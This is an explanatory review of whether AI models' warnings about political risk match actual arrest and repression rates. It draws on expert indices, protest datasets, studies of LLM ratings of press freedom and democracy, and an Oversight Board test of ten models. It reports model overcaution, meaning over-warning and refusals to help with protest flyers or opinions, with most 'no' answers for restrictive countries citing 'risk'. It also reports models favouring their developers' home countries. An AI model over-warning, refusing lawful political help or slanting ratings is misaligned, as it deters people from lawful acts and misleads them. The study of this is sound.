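# Are AI warnings about political risk calibrated to actual repression?

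## What a political risk warning claims and how it can be checked

A political risk warning is a statement by an AI model that speech, protest or other political activity may bring legal punishment or violence. The term also covers advice against acting and refusals to help on grounds of danger. People get such warnings when they ask a chatbot whether they can safely criticise the government online, join a demonstration or share a joke about a president. They may give up a lawful act needlessly if a warning overstates the danger, or be unprepared for arrest if it understates it.

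It should be possible to check the warnings against how often governments arrest people for the acts in question, because monitors count many of the arrests. Nobody appears to have published a study that directly compares the risks in models' warnings with arrest counts. Some researchers have measured models' statements about politics, and others have measured repression. Any verdict on the warnings has to be inferred by comparing these two sets of data, and it is limited by the gaps in both.

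### Four claims in one answer

Suppose someone asks whether it is safe to join a march against the government. A cautious reply might mention that the law bans unauthorised assemblies, that police have detained protesters before, that the person could be arrested, and that the penalty is up to five years in prison. This one warning contains four claims: a law exists, the authorities enforce it, this person will probably suffer for marching, and the punishment will have a certain severity.

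Each claim needs different evidence. A statute book shows whether the law exists, and a handful of court cases is enough to prove that the authorities enforce it. But a handful of cases can't show how likely any one person is to be prosecuted. In a hypothetical country where insulting the president is illegal, prosecutors might bring 200 cases a year while five million people a year post something the law covers. The law exists and is enforced, but the chance that a given poster ends up in court is only 1 in 25,000. If "likely" means better than even, a model that called prosecution likely would overstate the risk by a factor of more than 12,000.

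A model can also understate the risk. In a city with no law against protest, police might still clear every march by detaining people under a traffic ordinance. A model that relied only on the protest laws would then reassure people who had a good chance of being held overnight.

Specialists in repression routinely distinguish laws from their enforcement. Freedom House (2026), an American organisation that rates political freedom around the world, gives more weight to practice than to legal guarantees. Its analysts consider whether insulting the president or other officials is a crime, how broad the prohibitions are and how vigorously the authorities enforce them. Someone could answer all of these questions correctly and still not know what usually happens to a person who insults an official.

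Severity needs the same care, because the statutory maximum is easy to look up but may be far from the sentence courts usually hand down. The word "could" also makes a warning almost impossible to refute. "You could be arrested" is true whether the risk is one in two or one in a million, so no count of arrests can refute it until someone assigns the phrase a probability. That has to be done before choosing a scoring rule.

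### Calibration

Calibration is agreement between stated risks and observed frequencies. If a model gives a 2% risk to each of a thousand acts, about twenty of them should end in the harm named. Written out, for every stated risk *p*:

P(harm | stated risk = *p*) = *p*

Over-warning means stating a risk higher than the frequency supports, and under-warning means stating one lower.

A model can put countries in the right order without being calibrated. Suppose police arrest 1% of marchers in country A, 2% in B and 3% in C, and a model estimates the risks at 30%, 60% and 90%. The order is right, but every estimate is thirty times too high. A model that gave an estimate of 2% for all three countries would be calibrated if equal numbers of people marched in each, because police would arrest 2% of marchers across the three countries. But it would be little help to someone deciding whether to march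 in C. A good warning has to get the level of risk right and distinguish dangerous places from safe ones.

A model's scores can rise and fall with experts' scores and still be consistently lower or higher. In *Large Language Models Are Democracy Coders with Attitudes*, Weidmann, Faulborn and García (2025) had GPT-4o and Llama-3.1 answer questions about 171 countries that experts answer for V-Dem, a large dataset on democracy. The models' answers correlated with the experts' scores, at an average of 0.64 for GPT-4o and 0.5 for Llama-3.1. Yet GPT-4o rated about 80% of the countries lower than the experts did, and Llama-3.1 rated 97% of them higher. A correlation coefficient cannot detect that kind of shift. Weidmann and colleagues write of "differences" rather than "error" because nobody knows the true value of a concept like democratic quality. The number of arrests does have a true value,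 even if it is hard to get.

### Base rates and denominators

The frequency against which to check a warning is the base rate, the share of people doing a given act, in a given place and period, who suffer a given harm:

base rate = people who did the act and suffered the harm ÷ people who did the act

The denominator is usually the missing figure. Arrests make news and leave paperwork, but most people who marched and went home, or posted and heard nothing, leave no record that anyone collects.

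*Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet* (Vesteinsson, 2026), Freedom House's yearly report on online freedom, describes a Tennessee man whom police arrested and jailed for 37 days over a Facebook meme that made light of the murder of the activist Charlie Kirk. The case shows that this can happen in the United States. Estimating the risk would also require knowing how many Americans posted comparable jokes, a figure Vesteinsson does not give. The risk to each person would be grave if only ten people had posted them, but very small if a million had and a few dozen were jailed.

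A risk estimate also depends on the unit in its denominator. For somebody who posts 300 times a year, a risk of 1 in 100,000 per post comes to an annual risk of about 0.3%, if each post carries the same independent risk. With protests, the usual mistake is to confuse the risk per event with the risk per person. Oxus Society's *Mapping Patterns of Dissent in Eurasia*, which introduced a database of protests in Central Asia, reports that over a quarter of Kazakhstan's protests ended in arrests or the use of force. A protester's own risk can be much lower than one in four. Suppose there are 100 protests of 200 people each, and police arrest five people at each of 25 protests. A quarter of the protests end in arrests, but police arrest only 125 of the 20,000 participants, or about 0.6%.

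In the same analysis, ten more protesters were associated with about one more arrest. This figure is the slope of a regression line, which describes how arrests grow with the size of the crowd. It is closer to a personal risk but still isn't one, because the share of people arrested at a typical protest could be higher or lower than one in ten.

The base rate also depends on which group the user is compared with. In the Oxus Society's regression, the government's response varied with the protest's size, target, location and links to opposition groups. A student at the back of a large march over pensions and an opposition organiser at the front of a small one face different risks, even in the same city. A narrower group gives a more relevant rate but fewer cases to estimate it from, and eventually there are too few to use. A model given only the user's country and proposed action can at best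 be calibrated for the average person there who does the same thing.

### From police contact to sentence

The harm also needs to be specified, because joining a march can lead to anything from a police stop to a prison term. An officer may stop someone, take their name or phone them afterwards. Only some of these contacts lead to arrest, some arrests to a charge, some charges to a conviction, and some convictions to prison rather than a fine. The figures below are invented to show the arithmetic for a march of 10,000 people.

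| Step | People | Share of all marchers |
|---|---|---|
| Police contact | 300 | 3% |
| Arrest | 100 | 1% |
| Charge | 40 | 0.4% |
| Conviction | 20 | 0.2% |
| Prison sentence | 2 | 0.02% |

The chance of prison is the product of the chances of passing each step: 0.03 × 1/3 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.0002. Estimates of 3% and 0.02% for the risk of the same march can therefore both be correct, despite differing by a factor of 150, if the first refers to detention and the second to prison. A warning that moves from "police have detained protesters" to "up to five years in prison" combines the frequency of detention, at the top of the table, with the severity of prison, at the bottom.

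Real cases don't always follow this sequence. Police sometimes arrest people at home weeks after a march, having had no contact with them on the day. One person can be arrested several times in a year, so the number of arrests can exceed the number of people arrested. Courts are slow, and this year's convictions often stem from last year's marches, which makes it risky to calculate conviction rates from annual totals. The worst harm doesn't always come at the last step either. The Tennessee man spent 37 days in jail as a result of his arrest, and a beating or the loss of a job may never appear in court statistics.

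### Expert indices

Since base rates are scarce, anyone checking a model's warnings will probably compare them with a published expert index or event dataset. Expert indices score countries wholly or largely on specialists' judgements. Event datasets list individual protests, arrests or attacks, which coders compile mostly from the news.

V-Dem, which supplied the questions for Weidmann and colleagues' test, is the most elaborate of the indices. It typically has five experts, from a pool of more than 4,000, rate each country in each year. They choose among ordered categories, such as five descriptions of media bias running from worst to best. A statistical model then estimates how reliable each expert is and how strictly they read the categories, using experts who rate several countries and ratings of hypothetical cases. The model converts the answers into a point on a continuous scale, usually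 between –5 and 5, with a range of uncertainty. The procedure depends on having enough experts. V-Dem's *Cautionary Notes* to an earlier release warned that estimates from fewer than five experts sometimes moved a good deal, most likely because experts had left and not because the country had changed.

One survey question in this family is very similar to what people ask chatbots. The Digital Society Project's *DSP Codebook v8* (2026) describes a survey on politics and the internet that covers 2000 to 2025 and uses V-Dem's statistical model. For a citizen who posts political content online that runs counter to the government, experts judge "what is the likelihood that citizen is arrested". They choose from "extremely likely", "likely", "unlikely" and "extremely unlikely".

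None of the four options has a percentage attached, so one expert's "unlikely" may mean one in ten and another's one in ten thousand. The statistical model can correct for an expert who is stricter than the others, but only by comparing experts with one another, not with arrests. If all of them overestimate the danger, perhaps because they read the same news about the same trials, the score will too. The scale also has no unit of risk, so a score of 2 doesn't mean half the danger of a score of 1. This is probably the best item available for ranking countries by the danger of posting, but it can't be used to check whether an AI model's estimate of 5% is right.

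Freedom House decides its scores through discussion. For the 2026 edition of its main survey, *Freedom in the World*, 134 analysts and 28 advisers covered 195 countries and 13 territories. Analysts propose 0 to 4 points on each of 25 questions, ten on political rights and fifteen on civil liberties, for a maximum of 100, and defend their scores at review meetings. One question covers whether people can express personal views without fear of surveillance or retribution, and another covers freedom of assembly.

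The assembly question covers bans on protests, cumbersome permits, arrests and assaults of peaceful demonstrators, blocked websites, and limits on petitions and panel discussions. Two countries can both score 2, one for obstructing permits and the other for police beatings of protesters. Analysts start from the previous year's score and typically change it only after a real development, though they occasionally register gradual change. This keeps scores steady, but arrests could rise slowly for a while without changing them. *Freedom on the Net*, Freedom House's separate index of online freedom, uses 21 questions and a 100-point scale. Its 2026 edition covers only 38 countries, after Freedom House paused coverage of 34 others.

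The World Press Freedom Index, published by Reporters Without Borders (RSF), scores countries from 0 to 100 and ranks them. This year Norway came first and Eritrea last (RSF, 2026). The index has five components, which are the political, economic and sociocultural context, the legal framework and safety (Global Investigative Journalism Network, 2026). According to Cliffipedia's entry *World Press Freedom Index*, the scores rest partly on a questionnaire, the method changed dramatically in 2022, and the index doesn't cover human rights violations in general. Comparisons between scores from before and after the 2022 change are therefore doubtful. Because the index is about journalism, a country's score can also fall when newspapers go bankrupt, which has no bearing on whether people who aren't journalists can protest safely.

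### Event datasets

Event datasets look more promising because they at least include arrests. ACLED, which monitors political violence and protest in every country, defines a demonstration as an in-person gathering of three or more people for a shared cause. Its researchers search thousands of sources in over 75 languages and record an event when at least one source reports it. They sort peaceful protests into three types. "Peaceful protest" means that nobody intervened. "Protest with intervention" covers arrests and physical attempts to break up the protest without serious injury. "Excessive force against protesters" covers lethal violence and serious injuries.

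This sorting loses most of the detail a calibration test needs. ACLED records a march as one "protest with intervention" whether police detained one person, detained four hundred, or only pushed the crowd down the street. If some demonstrators threw stones, it records the whole day as a riot, regardless of what happened to the peaceful majority. The data has a column for deaths, with missing information entered as zero, but none for the number of people arrested, so a user has to look for that in the written notes, which may not include it. ACLED also tags protests and riots with crowd size, but the tag can be no more accurate than the news report it comes from.

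ACLED's coverage of arrests away from protests is worse. It records an ordinary judicial arrest only when the detainee is particularly significant, or when the arrests are politically significant and on a mass scale. It also cautions that its data on these arrests are not collected in a way that allows comparison between countries. If police arrest someone at home over a Facebook post, the arrest will usually not appear in the data.

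The Mass Mobilization Project, an academic dataset of protests against governments, has stricter criteria. It counts a protest only if it had at least 50 participants and a demand directed at the state (Clark and Regan, 2015, *Mass Mobilization Data Project Codebook and User's Manual*). Coders first search the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post*, the *Christian Science Monitor* and the *Times* of London. They widen the search only if these four newspapers return fewer than 100 articles for a country and year. The dataset can easily miss protests that foreign correspondents didn't cover. Because arrests help make a protest newsworthy, the protests it includes probably involve more arrests than average.

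For each protest, coders mark one or more of seven state responses: accommodation, arrests, beatings, crowd dispersal, killings, shootings, or ignoring the protest. Clark and Regan acknowledge that "ignore" is ambiguous, because the government may have done nothing or the newspapers may not have reported what it did. They think that in most of these cases the government did nothing. They call crowd estimates "notoriously vague" and use the lowest when sources disagree. This can inflate the calculated risk of arrest, because 50 arrests are 5% of a crowd of 1,000 but 1% of a crowd of 5,000. According to Binghamton University's *Mass Mobilization Project* page, the data cover 1990 to 2018, so they end four years before the release of ChatGPT.

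Percentages from data like these are easy to misread. The abstract of *Protest and handcuffs* (2026), a journal article on how arrests affect later protests, says that arrests make up approximately 14% of government responses to protest. Where one protest can draw several responses, as in the Mass Mobilization data, such a figure is not the share of protests that led to arrests, and still less the share of protesters who were arrested. Even in the United States, where several teams count protests independently, estimating personal risk from the data takes further work. *Data innovations on protests in the United States* compares ACLED with two American datasets to test what they can and cannot show about the risks of protesting.

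### Protests that do not happen

Better reporting would fill some of these gaps. Freedom House's China Dissent Monitor, for instance, documents protests in China, where the press seldom covers them. But reporting cannot record events that never happened because people were too afraid.

Ritter and Conrad, in *Preventing and Responding to Dissent*, describe two ways in which this happens. People who expect repression may stay at home, leaving no protest or arrest to observe. Or the government may impose curfews or bans or arrest leaders beforehand, so that only the most determined groups come out. To get around this problem, they used rainfall, which keeps some protesters indoors but should not otherwise affect a government's decision to repress. They combined daily rain records with data on protest and repression in African provinces from 1990 to 2012 and American states from 1974 to 1995.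 More dissent led to more repression where governments were unlikely to repress in advance, but had no significant effect where preventive repression was likely.

*Real-time Surveillance of Repression* (Andırın, Neggers and colleagues, 2022) draws on press reports for an example from Zimbabwe that shows how this affects the data. In March 2011 the authorities learned that the opposition planned a march, mobilised riot police and arrested organisers, and no march took place. In August 2018, after a disputed election, soldiers fired on crowds in front of photographers. A dataset of protests would contain plenty about August 2018 but nothing about the march planned in 2011. The arrest rate for a march with no marchers is undefined, but a table counting arrests at marches would show zero, as it would for a march where nobody was arrested.

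Deterrence also distorts the rate when some people do march. People who march despite the danger differ from those who stay home, and someone asking a chatbot whether to go may well be more like those who stay home. The direction of the distortion is hard to determine. A newcomer may face a higher risk than experienced activists if the activists know how to avoid arrest, or a lower risk if police recognize the activists and target them.

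Governments can also change how they repress people in response to the counting. In a mathematical model of protest, Andırın and colleagues found that when foreign powers punish visible repression, such as beating or arresting protesters, a regime may turn to less visible methods, such as harassing organisers. The number of arrests counted would then fall, even though the danger to anyone trying to start a protest was the same or greater.

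## Models' ratings of press freedom and democracy compared with expert indices

Several research teams have given language models the questions that experts answer for press freedom and democracy indices, then compared the two sets of answers. The comparison shows whether a model rates a country as more or less free than the experts do, and whether the difference is consistent across countries. It cannot establish whether a warning about arrest is right.

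### Press freedom in 180 countries

The largest comparison uses the World Press Freedom Index from Reporters Without Borders (RSF). In early 2025, Loaiza, Vestrelli and colleagues asked six models RSF's 117 survey questions about each of 180 countries (*The Democratic Paradox in Large Language Models' Underestimation of Press Freedom*, 2025). The models were GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 from the United States, DeepSeek-Chat and Qwen2.5-32B from China, Mistral Large from France and Falcon-180B from the United Arab Emirates.

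A typical question was "In Cameroon, is the broadcast licensing process transparent?", and the model had to reply with only the letter of its answer. The best answer earned 100 points and the worst 0, with the others evenly spaced in between. RSF does not publish scores for single questions, so the researchers averaged the model's answers and compared the averages with RSF's scores for the five components of its index.

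All six models scored press freedom lower than the index on average. In the table below, the first two columns of figures come from Loaiza and colleagues, and the last two follow from the straight lines they fitted to each model's gaps.

| Model | Average gap, in points | Countries rated below the index | Predicted score where the index gives 80 | Predicted score where the index gives 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
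| GPT-4 | –16.8 | 97% | 59 | 18 |
| Gemini 1.5 | –16.8 | 96% | 55 | 22 |
| Falcon | –16.6 | 89% | 47 | 31 |
| Qwen | –16.0 | 93% | 56 | 24 |
| Mistral | –11.9 | 87% | 61 | 27 |
| DeepSeek | –5.6 | 71% | 70 | 29 |

The abstract gives the second column's range as 71% to 93%, but the main text reports 97% for GPT-4 and 96% for Gemini, so the range should be 71% to 97%.

The lines have the form gap = *a* + *b* × index score. For Gemini, *a* is 1.684 and *b* is –0.329. For a country with an index score of 80, the predicted gap is 1.684 – 26.32, or about –25 points, for a Gemini score of about 55. For a country with an index score of 30, the predicted gap is only about –8 points, for a Gemini score of about 22. Two countries 50 points apart in the index are therefore predicted to be about 34 points apart in Gemini's ratings, and only 16 apart in Falcon's. The models' scores fell furthest below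 the index for the freest countries, which is the paradox in the paper's title. The lines fit loosely, though, with Gemini's accounting for 14% of the variation in its gaps and those for GPT-4 and DeepSeek for about 7%.

The table of coefficients labels the explanatory variable "LLM Scores", but the text and the equation use the index score, so there is some doubt about what the lines describe. The variable is probably the index score. A fitted line passes through the averages of both variables, so each model's line and average gap give the average of the explanatory variable. That average is about 56 for all six models, as expected if the variable is the index, which has the same average in every comparison. The models' own average scores differ by up to 11 points.

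Part of the slope may be an artefact of noise in the index. The gap is the model's score minus the index score, and the line relates that gap to the index score again. If RSF's experts happen to rate a country five points too high, its index score rises by five and its gap falls by five, although the model has done nothing differently. For a model that differed from the truth only by a constant, the expected slope would be

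*b* = –(variance of the noise ÷ total variance of the index scores)

Noise would have to make up a third of the variance to produce Gemini's slope by itself, and two thirds to produce Falcon's. That seems too much for an index built on 117 questions, so noise probably explains only part of each slope.

The answer scale could also have pushed the ratings toward the middle. In the question about Cameroon, the middle option was "No opinion", which was worth 50 points. If a model chose this option because it had little information about a country, the answer would lower a free country's score and raise an unfree country's score. But that can't be the whole explanation either, because five of the six models scored below the index even where the index was only 30.

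Loaiza and colleagues repeated the survey twice for 22 countries with the answers in random order, and the models still rated press freedom lower than the index did. They didn't try different wordings of the questions, and they compared the models with only one index.

### Democracy in 171 countries

Models' ratings differ less uniformly from those of a second index, V-Dem. Weidmann and colleagues tested two models on 53 V-Dem indicators that depend on judgement, such as media bias or the independence of opposition parties. GPT-4o mostly rated countries lower than V-Dem's experts did, while Llama-3.1 rated nearly all of them higher. On average, GPT-4o was 0.28 of a category below the experts and Llama-3.1 was 0.5 above, or 7% and 12.5% of the scale on an indicator that runs from 0 to 4. V-Dem released the expert scores after both models' training data ended, so neither model could have memorised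 them.

Not all language models rate countries lower than experts do. OpenAI's models did so in both tests, but Llama-3.1, from another developer, erred in the opposite direction on the same questions.

Both models' ratings nearly matched the experts' in countries where the experts agreed with one another, but diverged from them in different directions where the experts disagreed. Weidmann and colleagues looked at eight indicators in two countries where the models did badly, and found that the models did no better on facts that are easy to find, such as whether the government has banned a party, than on harder ones. GPT-4o's ratings of Niger were too low on both easy and hard indicators.

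Averaging the two models' scores reduced the difference from the experts to about 0.1, because one model was 0.28 too low and the other 0.5 too high. Averaging the six models in the press freedom test would still leave a shortfall of about 14 points. People asking a chatbot for advice don't know the direction of its errors beforehand, so they can't tell which models to average to cancel them out.

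Newer models' ratings still differ from the experts'. *JEV versus LLMs* (Denney and DiGiuseppe, 2026) repeated the V-Dem test this autumn with three models: GPT-6 Luna, a low-cost OpenAI model; Qwen3.8-27B, which has downloadable weights; and JEV, a commercial model that returns probabilities for a fixed list of answers instead of text. The average correlation with the experts was 0.63 for GPT-6 Luna, 0.59 for Qwen and 0.68 for JEV. The same calculation gave 0.63 for GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The newer models did no better, or only slightly better, than GPT-4o, even though they could have seen the V-Dem scores in training. None of them is among the strongest now available, so a top model might do better.

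All the models, old and new, did worse on scores that had changed since the previous year. *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (Songhori, 2026) found a similar weakness over much longer periods. Four models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, rated the power of the state and of civil society in twelve countries for each decade up to 2020. Claude's civil society ratings for France had a rank correlation of 0.87 with V-Dem's, but only 0.40 when Songhori compared changes from one decade to the next. For the United Kingdom, the correlation was 0.70 for the ratings and 0.21 for the changes, so a model's ratings can reflect that a country has become freer over two centuries without accurately showing when the changes happened.

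The four models also differed on when civil society had gained or lost power, most of all in Lebanon. Translating the prompt into French, Chinese, Persian, Spanish or Arabic changed countries' scores by only about 0.3 to 0.5 points on a ten-point scale. Songhori cautions that the models were almost certainly trained on V-Dem's data, so they may match it partly because they memorized it.

### Whether free countries lose points for criticising themselves

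Loaiza and colleagues suggest that the models rate free countries too harshly because journalists there report on censorship, lawsuits and threats, and negative stories spread more widely than positive ones. Authoritarian governments suppress such reports, so a model's training text would contain far more about the failings of Norway's press than about those of Eritrea's.

This idea is plausible, but the researchers did not test it, and their results support only half of it. If missing criticism made unfree countries look better, the models should have rated those countries higher than the index does. At an index score of 30, only Falcon's line is above the index, and by less than one point. The explanation could still hold if some other cause lowered every country's score and hid the effect, but that cause would then need explaining.

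The V-Dem results are harder to reconcile with a general penalty for self-criticism. Llama-3.1 presumably learned from much of the same web text as GPT-4o, yet it rated almost every country too high. The pattern across countries may also be the reverse of the one in the press freedom test, where GPT-4 was harshest on the freest countries. Weidmann and colleagues found, in a preprint of their article, that V-Dem's experts disagree less as countries become richer and more democratic. GPT-4o's ratings were lowest relative to the experts' where the experts disagreed, so it was probably harshest on poorer and less democratic countries. The two tests used different questions and model versions, and the inference from disagreement is indirect, but a general penalty should have appeared in both.

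Other tests suggest that the direction of the bias depends on the question. In *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), models associated Western industrialised countries with credibility and resilience. When the task was about breaches of international law, they were biased against the major military powers, Western or not.

The amount of documentation seems to matter, but it doesn't have to come from inside the country. For *Evaluating Free AI Chatbots on Civic and Human-Rights Topics* (2026), Dragomir, Autheman and colleagues had experts grade the free versions of eight chatbots on 30 sensitive topics in 15 countries. Specialists first wrote a short reference text on each topic. A separate group then scored the chatbots' paragraphs from 1 to 5 for neutrality, factual accuracy, balance and tone.

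Egypt tied with Brazil for the highest score on factual accuracy, 4.38, ahead of Canada and Japan at 4.25. Several chatbots described in detail how Egyptian police persecute gay people, including through "debauchery" laws, raids, online entrapment and forced medical examinations. Dragomir and colleagues attribute this to decades of work by human rights groups and foreign reporters. The chatbots tended to write vaguely of "long-standing tensions" in West Papua, where there are allegations of abuses by Indonesian security forces and of information blackouts. The evidence is only suggestive, because the topics were hand-picked and the countries' scores differed by only about half a point, but it is better explained by how much has been published about a place, by anyone, than by how free its own press is.

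A direct test would compare countries with the same index score but different amounts of critical coverage. If the self-criticism explanation is right, a small free country that is seldom in the news should lose fewer points in the models' ratings than a large free country whose newspapers have readers worldwide.

### Home countries

Loaiza and colleagues also report that five of the six models favoured their developer's home country. They define home bias as how much higher a model rates that country than its usual harshness would predict, so a model can show home bias and still rate the country below the index.

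The size of the effect is uncertain because the paper gives two sets of numbers. The main text puts the bias towards China at 11.5 points for DeepSeek and 9.2 for Qwen, and the bias towards the United States at 9.5 for Gemini and 8.1 for GPT-4. It gives 2.3 for Mistral and 1.9 for Falcon. An appendix table gives 26.5 for DeepSeek, 18.0 for Falcon, 6.5 for Gemini, 5.5 for GPT-4 and −2.9 for Mistral. A figure in the main text also shows Mistral's bias towards France as negative.

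Part of the discrepancy may come from the method. The paper's home-bias equation subtracts a model's average gap but ignores that its gaps are smaller in less free countries. Falcon's line predicts a gap of about +1 for any country with an index score of 30, which is 17.5 points above its average gap. If the United Arab Emirates scores about 30, correcting for this would remove almost all of the 18 points in the appendix. DeepSeek's line is much flatter, so the same correction would remove only about 5 of its 26.5 points. According to the paper, DeepSeek also rated China nearly 20 points above the index itself. The evidence of home bias is therefore strong in the Chinese case and moderate in the American one, while the bias in the other two could be close to zero.

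Tests with other questions suggest that some Chinese models favour China, but not that models generally favour their home countries. Chang, Weener and colleagues (2025), in *Do language models favor their home countries?*, asked four models to rate six world leaders. DeepSeek rated Xi Jinping higher than the other models did, especially when the question was in Chinese, but it still rated Emmanuel Macron above Xi. The French model Mistral did not rate Macron higher than the other models did. *PowerBench* (2026) tested whether 24 models would help one country gain power at another's expense, and found that American and Chinese models had a geopolitical bias in the same direction.

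Where home bias exists, it may come from the developer's choices rather than from the text the model learned from. A chatbot starts as a base model, which learns to predict text, and the developer then trains it further to answer questions the way the developer prefers. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, compared seven small models before and after this further training. They gave each model descriptions of disputes between two countries and made it choose which side had acted more justifiably. They also swapped the order of the countries to cancel out any preference for whichever was named first.

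Six of the seven models moved in the direction associated with their maker: the American and French models shifted against China, and three of the four Chinese models shifted towards it. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 went from roughly even odds of siding with China to about 18 to 1, although its base model had learned mostly from Chinese text. It was the only model that ended up clearly on China's side. Seven models is a small sample, and coin flips would produce a split at least that lopsided one time in eight. The test covered military and diplomatic conflicts, so it doesn't show where the ratings of press freedom come from, but it weakens the assumption that they must come from training text.

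### Biases in the experts' own scores

A model that rates a country lower than experts do is too pessimistic only if the experts are right. In 2024 the journal *PS: Political Science & Politics* published a debate on whether they are. According to a summary by Weidmann and colleagues, Little and Meng argued that psychological biases may have skewed expert ratings such as V-Dem's, as did Treisman in a comment on their article. On this view, the apparent worldwide decline of democracy could partly reflect growing pessimism among the experts, since more factual observations of institutions do not show this decline. Knutsen and colleagues, who include leading members of the V-Dem project, published a critique of the argument.

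A central difficulty is whether factual indicators can replace judgement. A government can keep holding elections, and even lose some, while it harasses reporters and packs the courts. Raters who count elections will miss these abuses, but relying on judgement may lead them to overestimate the abuses.

The debate is mainly about change over time and has limited bearing on comparisons within a single year. If experts had become too pessimistic by the same amount everywhere, their ranking of countries would be unaffected, but their scores would be too low. A model that scored countries even lower would then be less accurate than it appears, while Llama-3.1, which looks too optimistic compared with V-Dem, would be more accurate than it appears.

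Experts can also err in the other direction. *Revealed and Concealed Repression* (Titova, Canen and colleagues, 2025) models a government that can hide its repression. When hiding becomes easier, the government hides more and also represses more, so visible repression may fall while the total rises. The paper applies the model to Russia from 2020 to 2025, using opinion surveys to estimate the hidden part. Visible repression rose over the period, in line with Freedom House and V-Dem scores, but estimated total repression was near its maximum throughout. If that is correct, the indices made Russia look freer than it was before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and an AI model that rated it lower would have been more accurate. The estimate depends on the paper's assumptions and on how honestly Russians answer surveys.

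Titova and colleagues also mention that experts may overstate abuses, or play down small improvements, to persuade foreign governments to act. This is hard to check because the indices keep the experts' identities secret to protect them.

The indices may soon be less useful for testing models. In *Improving V-Dem Coding Transparency with Large Language Models (LLMs)*, Maerz and Weidmann propose using an OpenAI model with web access to give V-Dem's experts referenced background information, which the experts would then check. They plan to run an experiment during the coding of a future release. This could make the scores easier to verify, but if experts come to rely on what a model finds for them, their scores will be less independent of the models they are used to test.

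### From a country's rating to one person's risk

Suppose Gemini gives a country 55 for press freedom and the index gives it 80. A reasonable hypothesis is that the model will also exaggerate the danger of posting a criticism there, but this depends on several assumptions.

A model's ratings can show whether its warnings are calibrated only if both concern the same danger. Only 37 of the 117 questions in RSF's press freedom questionnaire concern the law or safety, and those are about journalists. A model could therefore be far too harsh about newspaper owners and still be accurate about the police.

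The effect also depends on how risk changes with the score. Suppose the chance of prosecution for a critical post is 1 in a million in countries that score 80 and 1 in 50,000 in countries that score 55. A model that treated a country scoring 80 as if it scored 55 would overstate the risk twentyfold. If the chance were 1 in a million at both scores and rose only below 30, the same 25-point error would not change the estimated risk. The ratings cannot establish which of these cases is closer to reality.

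Finally, the model has to use its general view of the country when it gives advice. None of these studies asked the same model for both a rating and a warning, so it's unknown whether the models that give the lowest ratings also give the most warnings. The format could matter a great deal, because a model had to answer the press freedom test with one letter, whereas a chatbot can mention a law, add that courts rarely apply it and ask what the person plans to write.

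The grading by Dragomir and colleagues is closer to ordinary use and points to a different weakness. When asked about elections in Egypt, the chatbots accurately described the constitution, the dominance of the presidency and the role of the army, but varied in how clearly they explained that the authorities disqualify candidates, harass organisers and imprison challengers. They outlined Saudi Arabia's formal institutions well but were more cautious about coercion. If the chatbots' warnings about political risk follow the same pattern, they will be more reliable on whether a law exists than on what happens to people who break it.

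If ratings carry over into advice, the press freedom results suggest that models would give too many warnings in free countries and about the right number, or slightly too many, in unfree ones. DeepSeek's ratings suggest it would give too few about China. The V-Dem results suggest that the error also depends on the model, and that GPT-4o would warn too much and Llama-3.1 too little. These predictions are country-wide averages, and details about the user may matter more. *Poli-Bias* (2026) tested how models describe international conflicts and found that adding a line about the user's nationality changed the answers considerably. The answers seldom moved consistently towards the user's country. Depending on the model, 12% to 33% shifted towards it and 7% to 23% shifted away. Two people who ask the same chatbot about the same march could therefore get different warnings because of how they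 introduced themselves, even if the model rated their country accurately.

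## The Oversight Board's test of protest questions in ten jurisdictions

Ratings of press freedom are indirect evidence about warnings, because nobody asked those models for advice. *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026) is more direct. It comes from the Oversight Board, a group of outside experts that makes binding decisions about disputed posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. The Board's researchers told ten models that there was a protest in a particular country, then asked for a flyer or asked whether there were good reasons to join. Meta funds the Board through a trust and made one of the ten models, but the Board says Meta had no role in the research. The results show no obvious favouritism, since Meta's model had one of the larger gaps between free and unfree countries.

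In March 2026 the researchers put seven requests to models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Two were for political criticism, one as a protest flyer and one as a satirical limerick. Three required a yes or no answer on whether a leader or institution had done a good job, whether the user should support it, and whether there were good reasons to join a protest against it. The last two were for a justification of violence and a limerick depicting or endorsing it.

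The test covered five restrictive jurisdictions (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five permissive ones (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). In each, the requests named four targets: a high office, a named leader, a governing institution or ruling party, and the government in general. With five repetitions, that makes

10 models × 10 jurisdictions × 4 targets × 7 requests × 5 repetitions = 14,000 queries.

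Technical failures removed 476, which left 13,524 responses.

The Oversight Board classed a jurisdiction as restrictive if it had explicit laws against criticising authority and there was evidence that the authorities actively enforced them, and as permissive if it had no such laws or hardly enforced them. Enforcement is a sensible criterion for a question about danger, but the Board judged it partly from Freedom House's scores and not from counts of prosecutions. The test therefore compares models' answers with an expert index, not with arrests. Freedom House rated all five restrictive jurisdictions "not free" and all five permissive ones "free", so the sample included no "partly free" country. A country could count as permissive and still arrest people for speech other than criticism of authority.

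The researchers sent every request in English from an internet address in Australia. They used developer interfaces, not a chat app, and switched off the cloud providers' optional content filters. They told each model to follow the user's instructions exactly, which may have reduced refusals. The chatbots people use every day could therefore be more or less cautious than these results suggest.

To identify refusals, experts labelled 1,090 responses by hand, and the researchers used these labels to build seven automatic classifiers, one for each request. They then tested the classifiers on 390 new responses that two people had labelled independently. The classifiers matched the human labels on 380 of them, or 97%. The ten errors were split evenly between missed refusals and false alarms, so mislabelling can't explain the large gaps between countries.

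### The word "risk" in answers against protesting

The question about joining a protest provides the best evidence about warnings. Models declined to give opinions equally often for both groups of countries, 41% of the time across the three opinion questions. Among the answers they did give, "no", meaning there were no good reasons to protest, was more common for restrictive governments. The Board then checked whether the rationales for these "no" answers referred to "risk".

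| Answers that there were no good reasons to protest | Restrictive | Permissive |
|---|---|---|
| Rationale refers to "risk" | 133 (57%) | 18 (12%) |
| Rationale does not | 99 | 127 |
| Total | 232 | 145 |

Questions about restrictive governments drew 87 more "no" answers than questions about permissive ones. References to risk can account for the whole difference, because "no" answers without the word "risk" were less common for restrictive governments. The contrast is also larger as a share of all questions. The researchers asked the protest question up to 1,000 times about each group, so the answer was a "no" that referred to risk about 13% of the time for restrictive governments and 2% for permissive ones.

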